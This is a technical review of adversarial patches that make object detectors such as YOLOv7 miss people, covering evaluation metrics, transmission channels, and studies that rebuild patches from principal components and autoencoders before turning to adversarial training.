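# Simplifying and inspecting adversarial inputs that reach object detectors through communication channels

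## What adversarial inputs, channels and simplified versions are

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns boxes, class labels and confidence scores for the objects in it. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians, and roadside cameras use them to monitor traffic. Adversarial inputs usually make a detector miss an object, such as a person in plain view. This failure is called evasion. Lu, Sibai and Fabry say in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that they built the first adversarial inputs that worked on detectors. Earlier ones had fooled image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image.

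Such inputs have proved easier to build than to explain. An adversarial pattern may consist of tens of thousands of pixel values, all tuned together by an optimisation procedure, and a person cannot tell by looking which of them make the detector fail. Some researchers therefore simplify the pattern and check whether the detector still fails. Others study what happens to the pattern as it passes through a camera lens, a compression program or a radio link on its way to the detector. No established method combines the two approaches, and much of the research on both covers only classifiers.

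### How a detector produces its output

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides detectors into two families, single-stage and two-stage. A single-stage detector, such as those in the YOLO series, predicts boxes and classes in one pass through a single network. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may hold an object, then assigns each region a class or the label "background". Both kinds produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate by the corners of its box, an objectness score and a probability for each class. The objectness score, between 0 and 1, gives the chance that the box holds an object of any kind. Some detectors, including Faster R-CNN, omit this score.

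Two filters cut the candidates down to the final list. The first discards every box whose confidence score falls below a threshold. The second, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box when several boxes for the same class overlap heavily. People choose the settings for both filters, and their choices affect what counts as a miss. Lu and colleagues found their face detector "too willing to detect faces" and raised its confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. Even without an adversarial pattern, a face that scored 0.7 would be detected under the old setting and missed under the new one.

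Evaluators judge a reported box by comparing it with one that a person drew around the object. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The result, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, the usual threshold for counting a detection as correct. *LFA* (2026), a paper on monitoring detectors in automated driving, gives a typical matching rule. Each detection is matched to the true box of the same class that it overlaps most, if their IoU is at least 0.5, and any unmatched true box counts as a missed object.

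Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) sets out how the COCO benchmark, a standard collection of everyday photographs, combines them into one number. Evaluators rank all detections of a class by confidence, match them to true boxes in that order, and recompute precision and recall after each one. Suppose that a set of images contains four people and the detector returns four boxes:

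| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.3 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The evaluators then take 101 evenly spaced levels of recall from 0 to 1, note the best precision that the detector achieves at or beyond each level, and average the 101 values to get the average precision (AP). In the example, the precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 after that because the detector never found the fourth person. The AP is therefore about 0.69. If the detector also missed the third person, the AP would drop to about 0.5. The mean of the AP values over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP). mAP@.5 uses a pass mark of 0.5, while the stricter COCO figure averages over ten pass marks from 0.5 to 0.95, as *A Comprehensive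 Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) explains.

Most work on adversarial patterns for detectors reports mAP, but mAP can fail to reveal evasion. AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Halving every score in the table would leave the ranking, and therefore AP, unchanged, as long as the evaluator keeps low-scoring boxes. But a system that ignores everything below 0.5 would then report no people. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) found a related mismatch in five current detectors, using unusual images without any adversarial pattern. On a benchmark that includes paintings, cartoons and sketches, all five lost almost the same share of their mAP, between 49.6 and 50.8 per cent. When the researchers changed the surroundings of ordinary photographed objects, the rise in missed objects ranged from 23.5 per cent for one detector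 to 71.8 per cent for another. Similar losses of mAP on the first benchmark were therefore a poor guide to misses on the second.

### Why a missed object is hard to explain

Lu and colleagues made small changes to a whole photograph of a stop sign, and Faster R-CNN no longer detected the sign. When they changed only the sign itself, the detector still drew a box but labelled the sign a vase. This misclassification can be examined because it produced a box with a label and a score. Many explanation methods start from such a score and work backwards through the network to the pixels that raised or lowered it. They produce a saliency map, an image that shows how much each region influenced the output. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that when a detector misses an object, "there's no starting point to propagate from".

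A detection can also be missing for several reasons. The right box may exist with a score just under the threshold, or the box may be in the wrong place. Non-maximum suppression may have removed it as a duplicate of another, or the network may never have formed a candidate there. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) counts these causes for a drone detector that uses an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. In 67.6 per cent of the detector's 15,215 misses, a box was well placed but scored too low, and in 21.7 per cent the box overlapped the object too little. Duplicate removal caused 8.7 per cent, and in the remaining 2.0 per cent no candidate overlapped the object.

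*ContextShift*, by contrast, suggests that a detector can also miss an object because it produces no candidate that overlaps it well enough. Zlotnikov and colleagues moved objects onto new backgrounds and checked whether any candidate, whatever its score, still overlapped the object by half or more. On the backgrounds that least suited the object, the share of objects with such a candidate fell by 22.5 per cent, while the average score of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3 per cent. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the lost objects. This does not contradict the earlier result, which breaks down all the misses of a single detector, whereas *ContextShift* tracks what changes with the background. Neither study involves adversarial inputs, but together they make it unsafe to assume, without inspecting the discarded candidates, that an adversarial pattern works by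 pushing scores below the threshold.

One of two workarounds for explaining a miss is D-RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, which lets the user supply a target box and label that need not come from the detector. D-RISE makes many copies of the image, 5,000 in most of the paper's examples, and masks random parts of each. It runs the detector on each masked copy and picks the candidate most similar to the target, where similarity is the product of the box overlap, the agreement between class probabilities and the objectness score. The saliency map is the sum of the masks, each weighted by that similarity. For a missed person, the user enters the true box and the label "person", and the map shows which visible regions bring the detector closest to reporting them. Because the similarity is a product, it approaches zero when any of its factors does, so the map will be mostly noise if no masked copy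 produces a candidate near the person.

*DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, starts instead from the output box closest to the missed object. In one example, the SSD512 detector missed a person. The nearest box was labeled "background", with "person" as the second most likely class, so the detector was close to the correct answer and the ordinary methods could explain that box's scores. This approach works well for near misses but is less useful when the closest box belongs to something else.

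### Patches and whole-image perturbations

Adversarial inputs for images come in two main forms, and Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, separate them with a formula each. A whole-image perturbation adds a small change to every part of the picture:

x\* = x + Δx

Here x is the original image, Δx the change and x\* the result, and the size of Δx is usually small enough that a person does not notice it. An adversarial patch replaces one region outright:

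x\* = x ⊙ (1 − m) + v ⊙ m

The mask m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, v is the adversarial pattern, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern can take any colour inside the mask, where a person can plainly see it, and the rest of the image does not change.

According to Zheng and colleagues, early attacks on detectors made small changes to the whole image, and later attacks used patches because they are more practical. Someone can print a patch and carry it, whereas changing the whole image requires access to the image data. They also distinguish hiding attacks, which cause evasion by making an object disappear from the output, from appearing attacks, which make the detector report an object that is not there.

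A patch also covers part of the object, which an added perturbation does not. Even a blank board across a person's chest makes them somewhat harder to detect. Any study of a patch therefore has to separate the effect of its pattern from the effect of covering the object. Researchers do this with a control patch, a harmless patch of the same size in the same place. For a whole-image perturbation, random noise of equal strength can serve as the control.

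### Channels

A channel is the path by which an input reaches the detector. In the simplest experiments there is none, because the researcher edits the image file and passes it straight to the model. In use there is nearly always at least one:

- A camera turns a printed patch on someone's jacket into pixels, at a distance, angle and brightness that the maker of the patch does not control.
- A codec, such as JPEG, compresses the image for storage or sending and discards fine detail to save space.
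- A radio link carries the image, or data computed from it, from a drone to a ground station, and adds noise and interference on the way.
- In collaborative perception, one vehicle sends another a feature map, the grid of numbers that a layer inside its model has computed from an image, and the receiving vehicle merges it with its own.

An attacker can send an adversarial pattern through a channel, but the channel may remove part of it. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone at up to nine metres and found that the detector's AP rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance grew, so the patches lost much of their effect. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that JPEG compression, cropping and rescaling also remove adversarial patterns, though their own more heavily altered stop signs survived such treatment. They add that detectors resize their feature maps internally, which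 might also disrupt a pattern.

Channels matter for simplification as well as for security, because a camera or codec already produces a reduced form of the pattern. If the lens blurs away a fine texture, that texture cannot explain why the printed patch works, however important it looks in the image file.

### Simplified versions and three tests of them

A simplified version is a reduced form of an adversarial input, made to show which part of the input causes the detector to fail. It may be a blend of a few components that many patches share, a small set of pixels, a sparse pattern or a summary map. Simplicity alone does not make a reduced form useful, since a blank square is simpler than any patch. Three tests determine whether a reduced form is informative.

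One is whether it retains the effect. The detector should fail on the simplified version much as it fails on the original.

Another question is whether the patch does more than a control patch. This comparison is needed because a plain patch can also lower a detector's score. In *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested a small version of the YOLOv7 detector on photographs of people. Its mAP@.5 was 0.96 without patches and averaged 0.57 with adversarial patches, a loss of 0.39. With plain grey patches it averaged 0.84, so nearly a third of the loss occurs without any adversarial pattern.

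The choice of control needs some care. In a separate look at one image, Bayer and colleagues recorded an mAP of 0.79 with grey patches and 0.75 with patches of random noise, so the two controls gave slightly different baselines. A meaningful picture can be a far worse choice. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports on a robot-control model, not a detector. The researchers inserted either an optimised adversarial patch or an ordinary image of a robot gripper into the model's camera view. The robot completed 46.8 per cent of its tasks with the optimised patch but only 30.4 per cent with the gripper picture; in a second setting the figures were 26.0 and 4.4 per cent. The gripper picture probably interferes because it resembles something the model needs to locate, and a detector of people might react similarly to a patch that shows a face.

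The last test is transfer, which means that an effect found on one detector also appears on another. Without it, a simplified version may only expose a quirk of one trained network. The stop signs that Lu and colleagues built against Faster R-CNN also fooled YOLO 9000, a detector of a different design, without further changes. But patches affect some detectors much more than others. Zheng and colleagues built patches for each of 11 detectors and measured how well each one still found people. On a scale from 0 to 1, average precision was 0.31 across all 11, with about 0.05 for Deformable DETR and 0.65 for YOLOv7. YOLOv7, the family that Bayer and colleagues studied, was the least affected, so what holds for its patches may not hold for detectors that patches affect more.

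The first two tests fit into a single ratio, the retained effect:

retained effect = (mAP with control − mAP with simplified version) / (mAP with control − mAP with original)

This report uses this ratio to compare results, but it is not a standard measure and the cited papers do not report it. A value of 1 means that the simplified version lowers the detector's score as much as the original does, and 0 means that it lowers the score no more than the control patch. With the figures from Bayer and colleagues, the denominator is 0.84 − 0.57 = 0.27, so a simplified version that lowered the score to about 0.70 would retain half the effect. Starting from the unpatched score of 0.96 would overstate how much of the effect simplified versions retain. A plain grey square, which has a value of 0 on the ratio used here, would then appear to retain (0.96 − 0.84) / (0.96 − 0.57), or 31 per cent.

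The ratio has the same faults as mAP, including that it misses drops in scores that leave their order unchanged. It becomes unstable when the original patch has little more effect than the control, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. A value near 1 shows that the part kept is enough to cause the failure on its own, but not that the discarded part had no effect in the original, since two different halves of a pattern might each be enough.

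### Explanations still missing

Liu and colleagues adopt a definition of interpretability as the ability to explain something "in understandable terms to a human". A simplified version can pass every test without meeting that standard, because a pattern with a tenth of the pixels may look just as arbitrary as the full one. Bayer and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that no explainability method gave a human-understandable account of why adversarial patches stop a detector from working, and that there was no straightforward explanation of why an optimised pattern looks the way it does.

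Later work has partly closed this gap. In August 2025, benchmark results from Zheng and colleagues suggested that defences have trouble with patches that imitate natural images because the patches' data distribution differs from that of the patches the defences were designed for. Zheng and colleagues rejected the popular explanation that high frequencies, meaning fine and rapidly changing detail, were to blame. Their finding leaves open what a patch does to the detector itself.

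Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, still found it "rarely clear" why attacks on detectors succeed, but they offer an explanation for the attacks they build. They find a minimal set of pixels that is enough by itself to produce a detection, then disturb only pixels from that set. When the box disappears, the reason is that the pixels supporting it have changed. They tested this on three detectors of different designs, which makes it the most direct causal account so far of why a box disappears. It explains the original detection, but not why a patch optimised by other means has its particular colours and shapes.

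Huang, Ren and colleagues again wrote in *AdvSerial* (July 2026) that no analysis had explained how physical attacks suppress the features modern detectors use to recognise a person. Their evidence is a set of plots showing that the detector's internal features for patched and clean images diverge, and heat maps showing that its response no longer follows the outline of the body. Both show a change inside the detector, but neither links it to a particular element of the pattern. The heat maps also come from Grad-CAM, a method designed for classifiers that assumes each feature map corresponds to some concept. Petsiuk and colleagues found that this assumption may fail in detectors, resulting in poor saliency maps.

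## Rebuilding 375 adversarial patches from a few components

In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, tested whether a few components can replace a whole adversarial patch. They collected 375 patches that hide people from an object detector, extracted image components that the patches share, and rebuilt every patch from a limited number of them. Then they pasted the rebuilt patches onto photographs of people and measured the detector's mAP. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for detectors before. The same four researchers and a fifth rebuilt the 375 patches with other methods, including neural networks, in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, a 2024 preprint and 2025 journal article.

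Both studies rely on the manifold hypothesis. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a paper on protecting detectors in aerial imagery, describe it as a common assumption in deep learning that high-dimensional data such as images lie on a low-dimensional structure, or manifold. For example, each photograph of a lamp on a turntable may have a million pixel values, but the turntable's angle determines all of them, so the photographs form a one-dimensional curve in a million-dimensional space. Wang and colleagues apply the hypothesis to pictures of objects, while the Fraunhofer group applies it to the patches themselves. If it holds for patches, a few numbers describe each one, and an analyst can study those numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The group points out that most earlier evidence for low-dimensional adversarial patterns comes from image classifiers and faint noise over the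 whole picture.

### The patches and the test

The target was the smallest version of YOLOv7 with its official weights. The photographs came from INRIA Person, a small collection of pictures of people. Bayer and colleagues replaced the collection's boxes with ones drawn by the detector, then manually deleted false detections and people who were mostly hidden. The "true" boxes in this experiment are therefore the detector's own output, which affects the scores discussed below.

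Each patch began as random noise. An optimisation procedure adjusted its pixels to lower the detector's objectness scores, with a penalty on fine noise to keep the pattern smooth. The researchers used five groups of settings, which differed in how far they rotated and resized the patch during optimisation, how long they trained it and how the step size shrank. The groups produced 175, 100, 50, 25 and 25 patches, so almost half of the collection came from one group.

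For the test, they pasted one patch at a time into the centre of every person's bounding box, without rotating it or changing its colours. The patched images went to the detector without passing through a camera or codec. As controls, they used eleven plain squares in evenly spaced shades from black to white.

### Principal component analysis on images

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a set of images by their average and by the main ways in which they differ from it. Sirovich and Kirby applied it to photographs of faces in 1987, and the resulting component images became known as eigenfaces, hence "eigenpatches". The procedure has four steps:

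1. Write each patch as one long list of pixel values, P₁, P₂ and so on.
2. Average the lists to get the mean image, P̄, and subtract it from every patch.
3. Find the direction along which the remaining differences vary most. This is the first component, E₁, and it can itself be displayed as an image. The second component, E₂, is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to E₁, and so on.
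4. Record how far each patch lies along each component. These distances are its weights, λ.

With k components, the rebuilt version of patch i is

P̂ᵢ = P̄ + λᵢ,₁E₁ + λᵢ,₂E₂ + … + λᵢ,ₖEₖ, where λᵢ,ⱼ = (Pᵢ − P̄) · Eⱼ

A small example has three patches of two pixels each: (0.9, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.2). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and their differences from it are (0.4, 0.3), (0, 0) and (−0.4, −0.3), which all lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6). With that direction as the only component and weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the formula returns all three patches exactly. A fourth patch at (0.8, 0.4) is not on the line through the other three. Its weight is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the formula returns about (0.64, 0.61), the nearest point on that line.

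The formula in *Eigenpatches* leaves out the mean image and includes only the weighted components. Applied literally to the example, it would turn the third patch into (−0.4, −0.3), which is impossible because pixel brightness can't be negative. Either the group's software adds the mean back, as standard PCA programs do, or it never subtracted the mean. The paper does show an average of the first sixteen components, but that is a different image from the average patch.

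A patch rebuilt from no components is the mean image, which is the same for all 375 patches. Some of the effect of a patch rebuilt from two components may come from this image. Bayer and colleagues give no mAP for the mean image alone, so their results cannot separate its effect from that of the components.

Bayer and colleagues ran the detector on the rebuilt patches, which is the only way to find out whether they kept the details that affect detection. People who use PCA on ordinary images usually pick the number of components by the share of pixel variation preserved. Rieck's tutorial on eigenfaces suggests about 95 per cent. *Example for Principal Component Analysis (PCA) on face images* (Melchior, 2017) reports that, for a standard set of face photographs, 50 components preserve 87.5 per cent and 200 preserve 98 per cent. That measure would be misleading for adversarial patches, because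 PCA keeps the patterns that account for most of the pixel variation, and a faint detail that adds little to the variation might strongly affect the detector.

### Results with 2 to 256 components

The table gives their mean mAP@.5 and the retained effect calculated from it, with the grey squares as the reference. For two components, the retained effect is (0.74 − 0.63) / (0.74 − 0.46) = 0.11 / 0.28, or 39 per cent.

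| Patch on each person | mAP@.5 | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | |
| Grey square | 0.74 | 0% |
| Rebuilt from 2 components | 0.63 | 39% |
| 4 components | 0.60 | 50% |
| 8 components | 0.58 | 57% |
| 16, 32 or 64 components | 0.57 | 61% |
| 128 components | 0.55 | 68% |
| 256 components | 0.51 | 82% |
| Original | 0.46 | 100% |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because a change of 0.01 in mAP moves the retained effect by almost four points, and individual patches varied by 0.03 to 0.07 around these averages. The stricter mAP gives similar results, with 36 per cent for two components, 56 for eight and 83 for 256.

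The first eight components achieve most of what a small set can. Going from 8 to 64 adds about four points. Beyond 64 the effect starts to climb again, which it would not do if the patches lay on a flat surface of eight or so dimensions. Once the mean is subtracted, 375 patches can differ in at most 374 independent directions, so 374 components would rebuild them all perfectly. Patches rebuilt from 256 components, more than two thirds of that maximum, still lacked nearly a fifth of their effect. A plausible reading is that the patches share a coarse pattern, which a handful of components captures, and that each also has its own fine detail, which is spread thinly over the remaining hundreds.

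In another experiment in the same paper, Bayer and colleagues varied the number of patches from which they computed the components. In the extreme case they used two, so every rebuilt patch was a blend of the same two images. The average mAP was 0.52, a retained effect of 79 per cent, which is almost as good as with 256 components computed from the full collection.

Two components can retain 39 or 79 per cent of the effect, depending on which patches they are computed from. Components computed from hundreds of patches are averages and lose sharp detail, while those computed from two patches preserve the detail of both. The researchers report that the rebuilt images look at best like one of the two inputs. A rebuilt patch can therefore work well without resembling the patch it is meant to represent, because a copy of another effective patch also works. An analyst cannot tell from the retained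 effect alone whether the components describe a structure common to all patches or merely reproduce one good example.

### Autoencoders

PCA can only add and subtract fixed images, so the surface it fits to the data is always flat. If a motif moves across the patch from one example to the next, PCA needs many components to describe what is really one change of position. An autoencoder can in principle follow a curved surface. It consists of two neural networks: an encoder, which reduces the patch to a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into an image. The space of possible lists is the latent space. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared difference between each patch and its rebuilt version:

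loss = ‖P − D(E(P))‖²

Here E is the encoder and D is the decoder. *Traversing the Subspace*, by Bayer and colleagues, uses a two-dimensional latent space, so E reduces each patch to two numbers and D reconstructs the patch from them.

They also trained a conditional variational autoencoder. The encoder of a variational autoencoder gives a range of likely codes for each patch, with a centre and a spread, instead of a single point. A second term in the loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises ranges that differ too much from one common bell curve. This reduces accuracy somewhat, but it helps codes drawn at random from the curve decode into plausible patches too. "Conditional" means that both networks also receive the group of settings that produced the patch, so the code contains two numbers plus a choice among five groups.

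Like PCA, both networks were trained only to match pixels, without any score from the detector, so any adversarial effect that survived was a by-product. They were also trained on the same 375 patches that they later had to rebuild. A large decoder could, in theory, memorise every patch and use the two numbers only to identify which one to output. A good result from a two-dimensional code would therefore not prove that the patches form a two-dimensional surface.

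### The later results

In the journal version, Bayer (2025) and four co-authors added two older methods. Isomap links every patch to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between two patches along these links. Locally linear embedding (LLE) expresses each patch as a blend of its neighbours and looks for a low-dimensional map on which the same blends still hold. Both methods produce a map but can't convert points on it back into images. The researchers used regression for this step, either with a random forest of five decision trees or by combining the five nearest patches.

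All the methods were tested on the smallest YOLOv7 again, using the INRIA Person test photographs. The last two columns give the retained effect with each of the two possible references.

| Patch on each person | mAP@.5 | Retained, against grey | Retained, against no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | | 0% |
| Grey square | 0.84 | 0% | 31% |
| PCA, 64 components | 0.70 | 52% | 67% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.72 | 44% | 62% |
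| Autoencoder | 0.73 | 41% | 59% |
| LLE, either regression | 0.75 | 33% | 54% |
| Isomap, nearest patches | 0.75 | 33% | 54% |
| Isomap, random forest | 0.77 | 26% | 49% |
| Original | 0.57 | 100% | 100% |

PCA appears to preserve two thirds of the patches' effect when the reference is no patch, but only about half when the reference is a grey square. This correction makes weak methods look much worse. The figure for Isomap with a random forest falls from about a half to about a quarter, although the detector's scores have not changed.

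Grey is an imperfect reference. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) found that all 28 detectors they tested were sensitive to the shade halfway between black and white. They suspect this is a side effect of training, where programs commonly fill empty space around images with that grey. An average over eleven shades includes that shade, and choosing different shades would move the zero point of the scale. A grey square also lacks the colours and smooth shapes of a rebuilt patch. A control with both, such as a flipped copy of the original, would be closer, but neither rebuilding study includes one.

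### Why the two baselines differ

The earlier study reports an unpatched mAP@.5 of 0.73, and the later one reports 0.96. Both ran the smallest YOLOv7, with official weights, on photographs from INRIA Person, and the later one reused the 375 patches. Neither version of *Traversing the Subspace* explains the difference.

Patch size cannot explain the difference, because these scores come from images without patches. The difference must lie in the boxes, the preparation of the images or the scoring. One clue is that the 2023 figures for ordinary and strict mAP, 0.73 and 0.71, are unusually close. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) tested a YOLOv5 model on the COCO photographs, and it scored 0.66 and 0.47. The detector in *Eigenpatches* had drawn its own "true" boxes, so wherever it found a person again, its box fitted almost perfectly.

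However, a detector evaluated against its own detections should score close to 1. The manual review may explain the lower figure. The researchers deleted the boxes of mostly hidden people, but the detector would still find those people, and each detection would count as a mistake. The scoring program may also have used a higher confidence threshold than the one used to draw the boxes, in which case anyone detected with confidence between the two thresholds would count as a miss. A change in either between the two papers would raise the baseline. Both explanations are conjecture, and only the group's own records could confirm them or rule them out.

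The grey squares had no effect in 2023 (0.74 against 0.73) but lowered the score by 0.12 in the later transfer study. According to *Eigenpatches*, the side of each square was 0.75 times the longer side of the person's box. If the box were twice as tall as it was wide, the square would hide three quarters of it, and it is hard to believe that this made no difference to the detector. In the transfer study, the same group used 0.75 times the shorter side, which would cover only 28 per cent of the same box. The 2023 description may contain an error, or the two studies may have placed their patches differently.

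Whatever its cause, the difference between the 2023 and later figures does not cancel out in the ratio. The same patches rebuilt from 64 components retain 61 per cent of the effect by the 2023 figures and 52 per cent by the later ones. With the no-patch condition as the reference, the later figure is higher, at 67 per cent compared with 59 per cent in 2023. Comparisons between methods are therefore safest within a single table.

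### Do the complex methods do worse?

According to the abstract of the journal version, sophisticated methods "offer no advantages over a simple principal component analysis". The table supports this for anyone who wants to produce rebuilt patches with little computation, since PCA has the lowest mAP@.5 and needs no neural network. However, its lead over the variational autoencoder is only 0.02, while individual patches vary by 0.04 around each average. On the strict mAP, the variational autoencoder is ahead with 0.53 against 0.54.

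The claim is much weaker as a statement about the structure of the patches. PCA described each patch with 64 numbers, while the autoencoders used two. The journal version still does not compare the methods at equal size. Its table of attack results includes neither PCA with two components nor an autoencoder with 64 dimensions, and the article does not give the number of dimensions used for Isomap and LLE.

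*Eigenpatches* allows a rough comparison, because it found that two PCA components retained about 65 per cent as much of the effect as 64 did. If the same proportion held in the later study, two components would retain about 34 per cent of the effect and give an mAP@.5 of 0.75. The autoencoders reached 0.73 and 0.72, so they probably do somewhat better than PCA per number stored, contrary to the impression the headline result gives. This is only an estimate, and the missing test is still needed, because the margin is within the spread between patches, the variational network also had the group label to help it, and the baselines differ.

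Pixel matching may also be the wrong target for all of these methods. Lower mAP shows that a rebuilt patch works better against the detector, but none of the methods were designed to preserve the details that the detector responds to. An autoencoder trained to reproduce both the pixels and the detector's response might give quite different results with the same two numbers.

### Rebuilt patches that look unlike the originals

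According to Bayer and colleagues, the variational autoencoder failed to reproduce most of the patches and instead produced many images that looked alike. Yet these images lowered the mAP as much as the more varied ones from the ordinary autoencoder.

A network that has only two numbers per patch, and is penalized for spreading its codes out, can keep its average error low by returning something close to the typical patch of each group. If the features that disrupt the detector are common to the group, the typical patch has them too, and only the individual arrangement is lost. In the experiment with two input patches, blends of two images served in place of all 375. Both results suggest that a handful of prototypes accounts for much of the effect. They do not show which features make a prototype work, and the variational patches have less than half of the effect against grey.

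The researchers judged the likeness between originals and rebuilt versions partly from a plot made with t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE). This method places high-dimensional points on a flat page so that close neighbours stay close. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out, it first computes how likely each point i is to have each other point j as its neighbour:

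p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points, and the sum runs over all points except i. The method chooses a separate width σᵢ for each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It combines the probabilities for the two directions of each pair, computes corresponding probabilities from the positions on the page, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

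t-SNE discards much of the information about distance. Suppose that three points have squared distances of 1, 4 and 4, so that two of them form a close pair. Adding 100 to each gives 101, 104 and 104, which is almost an equilateral triangle, with no close pair. In the formula, the extra 100 multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor and cancels, so t-SNE draws both sets identically. Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that for any plot with clear clusters, there is a dataset with almost no separation between the clusters that gives the identical plot. They also show that when points are nearly equidistant, as high-dimensional data often are, changing the distances by one per cent can turn one plot into a completely different one. In one of their examples, adding a single point destroyed two visible clusters.

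On the t-SNE plot, the average distance between an original patch and its PCA version was 2.96 in the preprint and 14.42 in the journal version, although the mAP of the PCA patches was 0.70 in both. The journal version included more methods, and t-SNE arranges all the points together, so each point's position depends on the others. The journal version's distances are also a poor guide to the patches' effect on the detector. Patches rebuilt using Isomap with a random forest were closest to the originals, at 5.62, but had the weakest effect. Those from the variational autoencoder were furthest away, at 49.79, and had the strongest effect after PCA.

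Bayer and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the patches themselves, and to plot how one of YOLOv7's inner layers responded to each patch when it was placed on the same photograph. In both plots, patches made with the same settings tended to fall together. This use of t-SNE is more solid because the groups are known independently of the plots, so the match is unlikely to be an accident of the method. The clusters' relative sizes and the gaps between them still mean little.

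The same caution applies to Huang and colleagues, who in 2026 plotted the features of clean and patched pedestrians with t-SNE and interpreted the gap between them as a consistent shift in one direction. A direction on a t-SNE plot has no fixed meaning inside the detector. The detector's confidence scores are better evidence because they come directly from the model. With patches, the average score for a person fell from 84 to 39 per cent, and 392 of 525 patched images dropped below the 50 per cent threshold.

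### Do the patches lie on a low-dimensional manifold?

Bayer and co-authors conclude that their methods capture some of the features needed to fool a detector, and take this as a further indication that the manifold hypothesis applies to patches. The first conclusion is well supported, since every method did better than a grey square, some with two numbers per patch. But the patches may resemble one another because the researchers made them in the same way, which would explain the results without the manifold hypothesis.

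All 375 patches came from one detector, one set of photographs and five closely related recipes. The penalty on fine noise pushed them all towards smooth shapes, and a few broad components describe smooth images well whether or not they are adversarial. Lee and colleagues argue that the usual way of optimising patches tends to converge on similar patches and is biased towards particular weaknesses of the model. To get more variety, they optimised patches for a YOLOv5 detector on a succession of small random samples of photographs. The 25 resulting patches made the detector miss 60 per cent of objects on average, compared with 67 per cent for one patch made in the standard way. If a different procedure finds more varied patches that work nearly as well, the low dimension of the Fraunhofer collection may partly result from how its patches were made.

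Working patches also exist elsewhere. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) describes finding patches that look like natural pictures by searching the latent space of an image generator trained on ordinary photographs. That space is also low-dimensional, but for reasons unrelated to adversarial patches. There may be many separate families of working patches, each of which can be described with a few numbers, and no single low-dimensional surface that contains them all.

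A fairer test would compute the components from one collection and use them to rebuild another. *Eigenpatches* partly did this. Its results were fairly stable when the components came from eight or more patches, even though most of the rebuilt patches had not been used to compute them. But all the patches were made for the same detector with the same recipes. The group's transfer study would provide a more varied collection for this test, with 280 patches optimised against 28 detectors. In that study, the researchers compared the features that an image classifier computed from each patch, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison misses similar structures in different places. On a t-SNE plot, the patches grouped by the family of detector they were made for. If components from YOLOv7 patches could rebuild patches made for another family, and the rebuilt patches still hid people from that family's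 detectors, the case for a common structure would be far stronger. So far, the published results for rebuilt patches cover only YOLOv7.

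## Training detectors on simplified patches

Training a detector on simplified patches is another way to check whether they keep what makes the originals work. If the few components used to build them are enough, a detector that learns to find people despite the simplified patches should also find people who carry the originals. If the simplification discarded the harmful part, the originals should still hide people from the detector, because its training would not have included that part. Bayer and colleagues ran this test in *Traversing the Subspace*, using the 375 patches they had reduced and rebuilt.

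### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means adding adversarial inputs to a model's training data with the correct answers attached. For a patch, the training program pastes the pattern onto a person in a photograph and keeps the original box and the label "person". Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, describe the usual procedure for image classifiers, in which the program makes new adversarial images at every training step, against the model as it stands at that moment. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, give the equivalent for patches on detectors. Slightly simplified, it is

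min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ ⊙ m), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the detector f, x for a training photograph, y for its true boxes and labels, and m for the mask that confines the pattern δ to the patch. L is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, and E is the average over all photographs. The inner part searches for the pattern, within a set strength limit, that most increases the current detector's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The two steps alternate because a pattern that was worst for the old weights may have little effect on the new ones.

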